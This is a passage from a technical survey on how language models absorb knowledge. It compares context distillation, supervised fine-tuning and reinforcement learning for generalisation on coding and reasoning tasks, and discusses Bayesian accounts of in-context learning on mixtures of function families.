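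Descriptions do have an advantage when the available examples are lopsided. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o new ciphers, including some that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Training on examples that favoured certain shifts made the model worse at the others. Training on the code for the ciphers gave more even results, and combining the code with the lopsided examples worked best. On this evidence, the online shop should not expect much from fine-tuning on its labelling rules alone. It would also need examples of how to turn written rules into labels, though not necessarily for every rule.

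### Moving prompt contents into weights

Since models use facts more flexibly in a prompt, another approach is to train a model to behave as if the prompt were there. This is context distillation, which *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes as using one language model in two roles. The teacher has the document in its prompt and the student does not. For a question x and a document d, training adjusts the student so that its next-token probabilities match the teacher's:

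p_student(next token | x, answer so far) ≈ p_teacher(next token | d, x, answer so far)

The teacher supplies the answers, so no one has to label anything. The student also learns from all the teacher's probabilities, not just the words of the document.

Distilling a document into a model provides much of the benefit of having the document in the prompt, but not all of it. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on questions about research papers, distilling each paper separately. On a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the correct answer, the model scored 0.148 without the paper, 0.558 after the best form of distillation, and 0.764 with the paper in its prompt, so distillation closed about two-thirds of the gap.

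How well a model learns facts depends heavily on how it is trained. In a popular method, used in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes an answer and the teacher's probabilities then correct it. Cho and colleagues scored only 0.390 with this method, compared with 0.485 for ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. They give two reasons. First, the method's usual loss, reverse KL divergence, scales the update for each token by the probability the student already gives it. If the teacher gives the first character of a part number a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.0001, the student gets almost no push towards the right character, even though this is where the document contains new information. Second, errors come early. If the code is ABCD and the student starts with X, everything it learns afterwards concerns codes that start with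 X, so it can't practise B until it gets A right. Their own method lets the teacher step in wherever the two disagree strongly.

In *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the system writes each document into its own small LoRA addition, after reinforcement learning has trained both the teacher and the student to do this. With Qwen3.5-4B, the better version of the system scored 44.2 on new documents from the two datasets used in training, compared with 46.7 when the document was in the prompt. On eight other datasets, it scored 47.8, compared with 42.5 for prompting.

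The second result does not show that training facts into the weights works better than putting them in the prompt, because the prompted model did not get the reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that were finished in time and matched the expected wording. On TriviaQA, one of the eight datasets, the prompted model scored 47.6 with the document and 48.2 without it, so something other than missing information was limiting its score. A fair test would give the prompted model the same training in how to answer.

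Writing a document into weights took 34 seconds on average. For a short paragraph, it took 6 seconds and saved about 2 seconds per question, so three questions made up the time. For the longest conversations, it took almost 14 minutes and saved 6.4 seconds per question, so making up the time took about 130 questions. These figures exclude 37 hours of initial training on eight processors. Newer methods aim to reduce the computation per document. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), for instance, replaces the separate training run for each document with a single learned mapping from documents to weight changes.

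Keeping a document in both the model's weights and the prompt is not necessarily safer. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that putting the original text back in the prompt after distillation can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Distillation had trained the student to do well without the text but had not controlled how it behaved with the text. If the shop distilled its product catalogue into a model, it would need to test the model again before adding catalogue pages to the prompt.

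## Programming problems and how far learning from one example carries

Someone who has studied the solution to one programming problem may be able to solve the same problem again, recognise it when it is presented differently, or solve other problems that need a similar method. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how far such learning extends in language models with prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

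### Five distances from a seed problem

The starting points, or seeds, were 64 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The main model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, has 4 billion weights and reasons in writing before it answers. It could solve each seed at least once in eight attempts, but not reliably. Each seed came with a reference solution that included step-by-step reasoning and a Python program.

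Suppose one seed is about a repair shop with a single workbench. Each job has a fixed start and end time, and the task is to find the largest number of jobs the shop can accept. The solution is to go through the jobs in order of their end times and accept each one that doesn't clash with the last:

```
count, free_from = 0, 0
for start, end in sorted(jobs, key=lambda j: j[1]):
    if start >= free_from:
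        count, free_from = count + 1, end
```

The tests for this seed might then be:

| Distance | Test problem | What it shares with the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem | The repair shop, in Python | Everything |
| Another language | The repair shop, in C++ | Story and method |
| New story | Possible flower beds lie along a fence, each between two metre marks. How many can a gardener plant without overlap? | Method, input format and test cases |
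| Same type | Each boat holds two people and 150 kg. How few boats can carry a group? | Only the broad type, "greedy" methods that take the best next step |
| Unrelated | In how many ways can someone climb n stairs, one or two at a time? | Nothing in particular |

For the real new-story problems, GPT-5.2 wrote a different story around each seed. Gemini-3-Pro then solved the new problem without seeing the original, and its program had to pass the original test cases. Problems of the same type are much more loosely related. One real pair is a maze with two rows and a network of bus routes, which both involve finding paths. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test case, and the score is the average success rate over eight attempts per problem.

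### Comparing methods at equal success on the seeds

Fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the reference solutions. Reinforcement learning trained it on its own attempts, with no solution to copy. For each seed, the model wrote eight programs, and each earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The method, GRPO, compares each reward r with the others for the same problem:

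A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If two of the eight programs pass, each gets A = 1.73 and each of the six failures gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the passing programs more probable and those of the failures less probable. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing, so the seeds had to be problems that it could sometimes solve.

Longer training tends to improve results on both the seeds and related problems. A method that solves 80% of the seeds and 40% of the new-story problems may therefore look better at transfer than one that solves 50% and 35%, simply because it was trained for longer. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues saved checkpoints during training and compared those with similar success rates on the seeds, an approach they call matched memorisation.

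The name suits fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning, which never gives the model a solution to memorise. The comparison also does not equalise computation. Fine-tuning took 1,900 steps, each a full pass over the 64 solutions, to reach a seed score of 0.69. Reinforcement learning took 220 steps to reach 0.71, but in each step the model wrote eight programs per problem.

### Results for a model with 4 billion weights

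| Method | Same problem | Another language | New story | Same type | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Prompt with the matching seed | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

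Prompting did best on the new stories, but it had an easier task than the other methods because the matching demonstration contains the solution. The model only has to copy the program for the same problem, translate it for another language, or recognize that it still works for a new story. A trained model has to recall the method from its weights. Even with a working program in its prompt, the prompted model failed 35% of the time.

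Demonstrations that didn't contain the solution lowered the model's scores. On unrelated problems, adding a seed to the prompt cut the score from 0.22 to 0.10. A randomly chosen seed also lowered success on the seeds themselves, from 0.26 to 0.21. Telling the model how the two problems were related helped with new stories, where a hint and a plain-language outline of the program raised success from 64% to 80%, but made almost no difference for problems of the same type. For this model, a worked solution is useful if the new problem has the same solution, and otherwise worse than no example. The choice of demonstration therefore matters a great deal, as it did in classification.

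Fine-tuning on the reference solutions mostly taught the model to solve the seeds. Between 100 and 1,900 steps, its seed score rose from 0.42 to 0.69, but its score in C++ rose only from 0.41 to 0.44, and its score on new stories stayed at 0.29. When both methods had a seed score of about 0.4, fine-tuning scored higher in C++ than reinforcement learning (0.41 versus 0.34), but reinforcement learning overtook it as training continued.

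Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the failed programs by cause. On the seeds, it attributed 116 of the original model's failures to the wrong choice of algorithm, compared with 62 of the fine-tuned model's and 44 of the reinforcement-trained model's. On the new stories, the counts were 177, 172 and 125. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to associate a method with the repair shop, and had trouble recognising the same task in the garden.

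In C++, 17.6% of the fine-tuned model's programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute these errors to imitating Python solutions. But compile errors can't be the main reason for the gap in C++ scores, because the model fine-tuned on its own solutions had them in only 6.8% of its programs and still scored no better.

That model was trained with the same objective as ordinary fine-tuning, but on solutions that the original model had written and that had passed the tests. On same-type and unrelated problems, it did almost as well as reinforcement learning. The losses on those problems therefore seem to come from imitating solutions from another source rather than from supervised training itself. In C++ and on new stories, reinforcement learning still did clearly better than both kinds of fine-tuning.

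Another variant resembles context distillation, with the demonstration as the context. At a seed score of 0.61, it scored 0.51 in C++ and 0.40 on new stories, better than ordinary fine-tuning at the same seed score. But it scored only 0.13 on problems of the same type and 0.16 on unrelated problems. The drawbacks of a demonstration seem to have been transferred to the weights along with its effect.

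### What 64 seeds can establish

With 64 problems at each distance, one problem is worth 1.6 points, and a score near 0.3 has a standard error of up to 6 points, so differences of two or three points in the table mean little. The 19-point gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in C++ is more convincing, especially since both methods were tested on the same problems.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-weight Llama model and, separately, with 256 seeds. Reinforcement learning again did better than fine-tuning in C++ and on new stories, though its lead on new stories was small with 256 seeds. On same-type and unrelated problems, all methods had similar scores in the larger experiment, so the 14-point leads for reinforcement learning on those problems in the table may not hold in general.

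There is good evidence that small reasoning models can do equally well on the training problems but differ greatly on close variants. The evidence doesn't show how large those differences are in today's leading models, which may recognise a familiar problem under a new story without any training on it. It also doesn't cover tasks without automatic tests, such as sorting the shop's messages by an unwritten rule.

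### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The experiment is part of a wider dispute over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). Its slogan comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a Llama model with 11 billion weights on a card game in which the player has to make 24 from four cards. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. For a queen, a two and two aces, the answer changes:

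```
Queen = 10:   (10 + 1 + 1) × 2 = 24
Queen = 12:   12 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 24
```

Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model, which solved 11.5% of the card games under the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised this to 15.0%, while further fine-tuning with the same amount of computation lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the rule change replaced compass directions with "left" and "right". The share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with fine-tuning. The slogan describes fine-tuning's collapse better than reinforcement learning's gain in the card game, which was only 3.5 points. Reinforcement learning also needed some fine-tuning first, because the original model's answers were too disorganised to score.

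Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reran the card game and traced much of the collapse to the training prompts, which had all stated the same rule, so the model could do well without reading it. When they stated a new rule but marked the answers by the old one, a fine-tuned Llama model scored 68%, nearly as high as on ordinary games. It could still play but ignored the new instruction. A team that fine-tunes on prompts with one fixed labelling rule could have the same problem when it changes the rule.

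Training with many different card values fixed this for some new rules. When all three face cards counted as 5, the Llama model's success rate rose from zero to 64%. On Chu and colleagues' test, where face cards counted as 11 to 13, its success rate reached only 6%. Adding written-out reasoning to the training answers raised that to 89%, compared with 76% for reinforcement learning. But that reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same game by reinforcement learning, so their method still relies on it.

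### Training length, data quality and model strength

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that there is no single answer to whether fine-tuning generalises. They fine-tuned models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning and tested them on other subjects. How well the models generalised depended largely on three conditions.

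The first was training length. After one pass, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had improved at mathematics but gained little elsewhere, and had got worse on some tests. Over eight passes, performance in other subjects typically dipped and then rose above its starting level. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% before training to 63.3%. Repetition mattered as well as the number of steps. With 640 steps each, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9%, and one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%.

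Data quality mattered too. Training on short human solutions of mixed quality to the same mathematics problems lowered science accuracy to 38.4% and success on programming problems from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on the long solutions raised programming success to 55.1%. The same training helped the 14-billion-weight model broadly, helped the 4- and 8-billion-weight models less, and did little or nothing for the 1.7-billion-weight model, which copied the length of the reasoning without getting better answers.

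These findings explain only part of the programming results. Zhang and colleagues' model was small and learned from other people's solutions, both of which should hurt transfer. Too little training is an unlikely cause, since performance on problems of the same type did not recover even after 1,900 passes, but a set of 64 problems may be too narrow.

Ren and colleagues compared fine-tuning with GRPO on the same problems, using the same number of weight updates, and fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. They warn that the two methods used different amounts of computation and that GRPO depends heavily on how the reward is designed. The fine-tuned model also learned from the solutions of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, while the GRPO model learned only from its own attempts.

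Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to equalise the data instead. Reinforcement learning normally makes several attempts at each problem (eight here), while fine-tuning often gets one solution. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Fine-tuning fell behind when it had one solution per problem. It caught up when trained on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, even though about 98,000 of them had wrong final answers. It moved ahead when trained on a mixture of 90% attempts from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

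This again suggests that the source of the solutions matters more than the training objective, as with the programming model that learned from its own correct solutions. It also means that someone had to do the reinforcement learning first. The size of the reasoning gains is also uncertain. Before training, the model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Guessing would give about the same score, so some of the later improvement may come from answering in the expected format. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar evidence from another study, in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores.

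### Changing the fine-tuning loss

Some researchers have tried to get better transfer by changing the loss. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrite the ordinary fine-tuning update as a form of reinforcement learning. In this form, the reward is 1 for reproducing the reference answer exactly, and the update is divided by the probability that the model gives to that answer. Unlikely answers therefore have a very large influence. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's usual loss, −log p, by its current probability p:

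dynamic loss = −p log p, with the first p treated as a constant

This also multiplies the upward push on the correct token's score, normally 1 − p, by p. The push falls from 0.69 to 0.21 for a token with a probability of 0.31, and from 0.98 to 0.02 for one with a probability of 0.02. The model therefore learns mainly from tokens to which it already assigned a reasonable probability, and learns little from unlikely ones.

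Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 mathematics solutions. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 15.9% on five mathematics tests before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after fine-tuning with the new loss. The tests cover the same subject as the training data, so these results show improvement on new and often harder problems, not transfer to other subjects. The solutions came from NuminaMath, the same family of datasets as the mixed-quality solutions that did damage in Ren and colleagues' experiment, so the new loss may help partly by reducing the influence of poor solutions.

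A surprising token can be a mistake in the data, but it can also be the very thing the example is meant to teach. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, make this objection and propose measuring how much the task itself helps to predict each token. They use a frozen copy of the original model to compute

c = (log p_with − log p_without) / (−log p_without)

where p_with is the token's probability when the model can see the problem, and p_without is its probability when the model sees only the solution so far. They limit c to values between 0 and 1. If seeing the problem raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, c is 0.70. If the token has a probability of 0.9 either way, c is zero, because it follows from the text before it. The weight on the token's loss then rises with both c and the current model's probability for the token. On mathematics and programming tests,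 this did better than ordinary fine-tuning and earlier weighting schemes.

Both methods still depend on the probabilities the model already assigns, which makes them a doubtful choice for teaching private conventions. Suppose the shop files refund requests for lost parcels under "delivery", but the model gives that label a probability of only 0.02. The ordinary loss pushes hardest on such unlikely labels, but Dynamic Fine-Tuning would push towards this one with a fiftieth of that strength. If the message does not make "delivery" more likely under the original model, Gu and colleagues' method gives the label no weight.

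## Transformers pretrained on mixtures of function families

GPT-3's developers left open whether a prompt can teach a model a new task or only helps it recognise one from pretraining. Researchers can study this by generating the pretraining data themselves, so they know exactly which tasks a model has seen and how often.

### Learning a function from its values

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models, on numbers instead of text. To make a training sequence, a program picks a random function f and some random inputs, and writes each input followed by the function's value:

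x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₙ, f(xₙ)

The model predicts each value from everything before it, and its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Every sequence uses a new function, so the model can't store the answers in its weights. It has to infer the function from the earlier pairs, which serve the same role as demonstrations in a prompt.

The model was tiny, with 9.5 million weights. Each input was a list of 20 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A trained linear layer fed these numbers directly into the network, without converting them to tokens.

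Linear functions multiply the 20 numbers by 20 coefficients and add up the results. On these functions, the trained model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Least squares, the standard method for this problem, is exact after 20. Memorisation can't explain the model's result, because using the closest of the 32 million functions it had seen in training would give an error of about 0.2. But when Garg and colleagues made the test inputs three times as large, the error after 40 examples rose to 0.58.

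### Two families in one pretraining set

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, used the same design and size of model to study pretraining data that contains more than one kind of function. They drew on four function families:

| Family | Form | Chosen at random for each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear | f(x) = β·x / √20 | All 20 coefficients in β |
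| Sparse linear | f(x) = β·x / √2 | Which 2 of the 20 coefficients are not zero, and their values |
| ReLU networks | A weighted sum of 100 terms of the form max(0, v·x) | The weights and each v |
| Sinusoids | f(x) = b cos(2πωx), where x is a single number | The height b and the frequency ω |

A mixture of families A and B has a weight w, the probability that a sequence comes from A:

D = w · D_A + (1 − w) · D_B

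If A is dense linear, B is sparse linear and w is 0.25, a quarter of the training sequences come from dense functions and the rest from sparse ones. Each sequence uses one function from one family and has no label identifying the family. Pretraining used about a billion sequences.

The model can predict better if it can tell the families apart. With 16 examples of a dense function, it has 16 equations with 20 unknowns, and even the best possible predictor has an average error of 0.2 on Garg and colleagues' scale. For a sparse function, there are only 190 pairs of coefficients that could be non-zero, and in practice only the right pair will fit all 16 examples, so the error can fall to zero.

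With 16 examples, a model pretrained on an even mixture of dense and sparse functions did about as well on each family as a model pretrained only on that family. This also held for other numbers of examples, for other values of w that included a substantial share of both families, and for mixtures of dense linear functions with ReLU networks. Pretraining on a mixture slightly reduced accuracy when there were few examples, but this loss soon disappeared as examples were added. Smaller models were worse at selecting the right family. On sparse functions, versions with 0.2 and 1.2 million weights did much worse than the full-size model.

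### Failures outside the pretraining mixture

The same models did poorly on families missing from their pretraining. The sparse and dense specialists each predicted the other's functions badly, for different reasons. The sparse specialist failed because no function with two non-zero coefficients can match a dense one. The dense specialist's method works on sparse functions, which are also linear, but it needs about 20 examples because it doesn't exploit the zeros.

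Some families overlap even more. Garg and colleagues' model trained on ReLU networks also learned linear functions, with an error of 0.34 after 20 examples and 0.01 after 100. A ReLU network can represent any linear function exactly, since v·x = max(0, v·x) − max(0, −v·x). Whether a function is outside the pretraining distribution is therefore a matter of degree, even in this simple setting.

On linear functions with 3 to 7 non-zero coefficients, the dense-and-sparse model's predictions lay somewhere between those of the two specialists, which suggested that a model might be able to combine families it had learned separately. To test this, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained a model on an even mixture of straight lines and sinusoids, then gave it examples from a weighted sum of one line and one cosine. It predicted well when either part made up most of the sum, but erratically when both contributed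 substantially. A model pretrained only on lines at least predicted values close to the best-fitting line. The evidence for this failure is limited to plotted curves for a few prompts, without average errors, so it doesn't show how large the failure is.

The last test stayed within one function family, sinusoids, and varied how often the models had seen particular frequencies. The frequencies were drawn at random and averaged 1. About 2% were above 2, and one in 3,000 was above 3. Yadlowsky and colleagues estimate that about 100 of the billion sequences had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5, but the exact calculation for their distribution gives about 23, nearly all of them above 5. The models predicted well for fairly rare frequencies but failed for these extreme ones.

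### The ideal predictor for a mixture

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, derive what a perfect model would do after unlimited training on a mixture. Let P be the prompt, consisting of the examples and a new input x. With squared loss, the best prediction is the average of f(x) over all functions, each weighted by its probability given the examples. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

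p(f | P) = p(P | f) · [w p_A(f) + (1 − w) p_B(f)] / p(P)

where p_A(f) and p_B(f) describe how each family generates its functions. The terms for A and B can be averaged separately, which gives

M(P) = π_A M_A(P) + π_B M_B(P)

π_A = w p_A(P) / [w p_A(P) + (1 − w) p_B(P)]

M_A is the prediction of an ideal specialist in family A, and p_A(P) is the probability of the examples if their function came from A. The weight π_A is the posterior probability of family A, and π_B is 1 − π_A. The ideal predictor therefore averages the specialists' predictions, using weights that depend on the examples.

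Suppose that family A is the lines f = bx and family B is the cosines f = b cos(2πx). In both, b comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observed value has random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. The examples are the points (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). Let y be the two observed values, (0.5, 1), and let v be the values of the family's curve at the same inputs when b is 1. The log-likelihood of the examples is then

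log p(P) = −log 2π − ½ log[σ²(σ² + |v|²)] − [|y|² − (v·y)² / (σ² + |v|²)] / 2σ²

This leaves out the probability of the inputs, which is the same for both families.

| | Line, f = bx | Cosine, f = b cos(2πx) |
|---|---|---|
| v | (0.5, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Average estimate of b | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Fitted values | 0.50 and 0.99 | −0.25 and 0.25 |
| Log-likelihood | −0.1 | −56.2 |

The cosine misses both points by 0.75, or seven and a half times the typical noise. The log-likelihood ratio is about 56 in favour of the line, which means odds of about 2 × 10²⁴ to 1. Even if only one training sequence in a million had been a line, the odds would be 2 × 10¹⁸ to 1, so the mixture weight hardly matters here. This explains why a mixture reduces accuracy so little and why the exact value of w made so little difference in the experiments.

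Suppose the examples come from half a line plus half a cosine, f(x) = 0.5x + 0.5 cos(2πx). Neither family ever generates this function, so p_A(f) and p_B(f) are both zero. Multiplying by the likelihood leaves them at zero, so no number of examples can give f any weight. With examples f(0.5) = −0.25 and f(1) = 1, the ideal predictor gives the cosine family odds of about 3,800 to 1, although the fitted cosine misses both points by almost 0.4. At x = 2, the predictor outputs 0.62, but the true value is 1.5.

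More examples don't correct this. If the inputs come from the usual normal distribution, each new point adds an average of about 6 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the line. The predictor soon becomes almost certain that the function is a straight line, which is also wrong.

### How closely trained models match it

Panwar and colleagues tested the formula on two groups of linear functions, one with a first coefficient of 3 and the other with a first coefficient of −3. They queried the trained transformer on extra inputs and solved for the coefficients that its answers implied. These coefficients were almost identical to the ideal predictor's, however many examples the prompt contained.

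*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) later tested the idea on a wider range of behaviour and reports that a posterior-weighted average of a few strategies almost perfectly predicts what transformers output throughout training. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) had described the same behaviour as choosing an algorithm and then running it. Panwar and colleagues' account needs no separate choice, because weighting the specialists' predictions has the same effect.

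The formula helps explain why sums fail, but not why the predictions were erratic. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained on values without noise, so once a prompt has several exact values from a substantial mix of line and cosine, it has zero probability under both families. The formula for π_A then becomes zero divided by zero, and training doesn't favor any one prediction over another.

The failure at extreme frequencies is different, because the ideal predictor could handle them. The training distribution gives every positive frequency some probability. Its density at frequency 6 is about 1.4 billion times lower than at frequency 1, but on the log scale that is a difference of only 21, and two points in the example above produced a ratio of 56. The ideal predictor could therefore identify the frequency from a few informative examples. The network failed because it had seen too few such cases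 to learn what the ideal predictor would do.

*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) reports a similar failure with step functions. As the examples became less probable under the training data, the network moved away from the ideal predictor and towards copying the value of the nearest example. A trained network can fail on functions that were very rare in pretraining just as it does on functions that were absent.

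### Models that do combine families

Müller and colleagues wrote partly in reply to the claim that transformers can't fit sums of functions. They trained a model on sloping lines and level sine waves, and it then fit a sine wave with a slight slope, which was in neither family. The ideal predictor does the same. It gives no weight to the sum as a possible function, but it predicts by averaging lines and waves, and the average of a line and a wave is a sloping wave.

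This works only while both families remain plausible. The waves were 0.2 high, just twice the standard deviation of the noise, so a few examples couldn't rule out the lines. In the line-and-cosine example, one family got practically all the weight after two points, which left nothing to average. More data can therefore make the ideal predictor worse. Given many examples from a sloping wave, it settled on a wrong curve. The trained network did better because it didn't match the ideal predictor and kept predicting a sloping wave.

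A model can learn to combine functions more generally if its pretraining data contains a combination. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained two models on equal amounts of data, which in both cases included multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. The first model's training data also included multiples of sin 3x, while the second's instead included weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x. The table gives their squared errors after roughly 30 to 40 examples.

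| Test function | Trained on single functions | Trained with one kind of sum | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four single functions, average | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |
| sin x and sin 2x (the sum in training) | 0.039 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| sin x and cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.09 |
| cos x and sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| sin x and cos x | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| All four | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.36 |

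The first model again failed on sums, and this time the errors were measured. On the six combinations that neither model had seen, including two pairs not shown in the table, the second model's average error was about 30 times lower than the first's. The second model did worse only on the combination of sin x and cos x, where both models' errors were small.

The ideal predictor for the second model's training data would still give no weight to a sum of sin x and cos 2x. The network must have learned a broader rule than its data required, perhaps a single procedure that estimates the heights of all four waves at once and so covers everything in its training set. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* may explain why a network would prefer such a procedure. In its account, simpler strategies have an advantage over complex ones that fit the data equally well.

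Products were harder to learn than sums. Training on one kind of product lowered the average error from 0.021 to 0.007, and training on four kinds lowered it to 0.003, although these averages include the products used in training. For both sums and products, the model needed examples of the operation but not of every pair of functions it might combine.

Pretraining on many families can have a similar effect. Panwar and colleagues defined each family by choosing 10 of the 55 possible squares and pairwise products of ten inputs, such as x₁² or x₂x₅, and gave these terms random coefficients, which allows about 29 billion families. As the number of families in pretraining rose from 10 to 5,000, the model's performance on unseen families caught up with its performance on the trained ones, but it also got worse on the trained ones. An ideal predictor for the training families would have kept its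 advantage on them and done poorly on others.

Linear families are also easier to combine than lines and cosines. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer trained on functions whose coefficients come from several separate subspaces, such as two different planes, can learn functions whose coefficients combine those subspaces. These combinations had zero probability in training. The proof covers only linear functions and linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in real transformers.

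In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained full transformers on linear functions whose ten-coefficient vectors lay within a given angle of a fixed direction. Once that angle reached about 120 degrees, the models did well on functions with vectors in every direction, including nearly the opposite one. A predictor that was ideal for the training functions would instead have chosen the closest function inside the trained region. The models did generalise, but over a smaller gap than the angle suggests, because in ten dimensions about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of the fixed one.

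Other results support the narrower conclusion of 2023. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) pretrained one model on linear functions, quadratic functions and ReLU networks, then tested it on square roots, cubics, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and networks with a different activation. On all four, it did about as well as the best of three models each pretrained on a single family, which was always the ReLU one. Each single-family model behaved much like an ordinary model of its family fitted to the examples in the prompt. On unfamiliar functions, the linear and quadratic models showed a jump in error at 20 examples, a known effect in least squares with 20 unknowns.

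Poor predictions on a new family may therefore be the best available fit from a family seen in pretraining, rather than erratic guesses. That fit can be fairly good if the pretraining family is flexible, as ReLU networks are. Pretraining on separate families does not reliably teach a model to combine them, but pretraining that includes even one combination sometimes does, so the evidence does not show that transformers can't combine what they have learned.

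### From functions to language

Language models read and write tokens, whereas these networks took in real numbers directly. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried sorting the numbers into bins and treating each bin as a token, but training barely reduced the loss. Their findings therefore remained untested in a token-based model.

Despite that failure, token-based models can learn from numbers. *Chronos* (2024) introduced a forecasting system that does this with the language-model designs T5 and GPT-2. As *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) explains, Chronos divides each series by its average absolute value, sorts the results into bins and predicts the next bin. The values 2, 4 and 6 become 0.5, 1 and 1.5 before binning. Forecasting is a different task from learning f from scattered inputs, so this result doesn't repeat the experiment on function families.

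The developers of such systems also put combinations in the training data. *Chronos* makes new series from weighted sums of up to three existing ones. *Chronicle* (2026), which presents a joint model of language and time series, describes artificial series built from two to five kinds of curve. In 80% of them the curves are added together, and in the others they may also be multiplied. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models benefit from seeing combinations, though Chronos used sums partly to make up for a shortage of good data.

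Extensive pretraining on text doesn't seem to supply the missing ability. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to fit functions, including |x| and x². The model could learn compositions of these functions from a prompt only if its fine-tuning data had included some compositions. After fine-tuning on a few kinds of composition, it could learn others from a prompt. As in the line-and-cosine experiment, the evidence is a set of plotted curves.

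They also tested Llama 2 on requests that required calling software tools. One copy was trained only on requests that needed a single tool, and another was also trained on requests that needed several. Both copies had the same number of training examples, and none of the test combinations appeared in training. On requests that needed several tools, the first copy's accuracy was 24.1% and the second's was 29.0%. Sixteen demonstrations in the prompt raised these figures to 26.3% and 32.0%. The demonstrations added only 2.2 points for the first copy and 3.0 for the second, so most of the second copy's lead existed without them. This is only weak evidence that training on combinations makes a model better at learning from its prompt.

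Selection between known tasks has a clearer counterpart in language. Wang and colleagues gave a language model sentences that it could classify by sentiment, type or location, with meaningless strings as labels. Only the demonstrations showed which criterion applied, and the model used the right one more often as the number of demonstrations grew. Llama 3 8B did little better than guessing on a rule unlikely to have been in its pretraining, a random linear mapping from words to ten labels.

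The formula also suggests that if "card means billing" fits the sixteen examples as well as the shop's own rule does, the likelihoods are equal and the posterior weights are the same as the weights from pretraining. The answer then depends on the pretraining mixture, which hardly mattered after two points on a line. The shop could change this by adding one message that the two rules would label differently, such as a complaint about an invoice paid by bank transfer.

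The comparison with language models is an analogy, because nobody can write down p_A(P) for a task in web text. The sum of a line and a cosine is clearly outside both function families. It's much less clear whether sorting a complaint and replying in French is a new task, a combination of two familiar ones, or something that already appears in thousands of customer-service transcripts. Yadlowsky and colleagues acknowledge that task families, mixture weights and combinations all lack precise definitions in natural language. Their experiments show that a model that chooses well among familiar tasks can appear to learn new ones, but they can't identify which tasks are familiar to a large language model.

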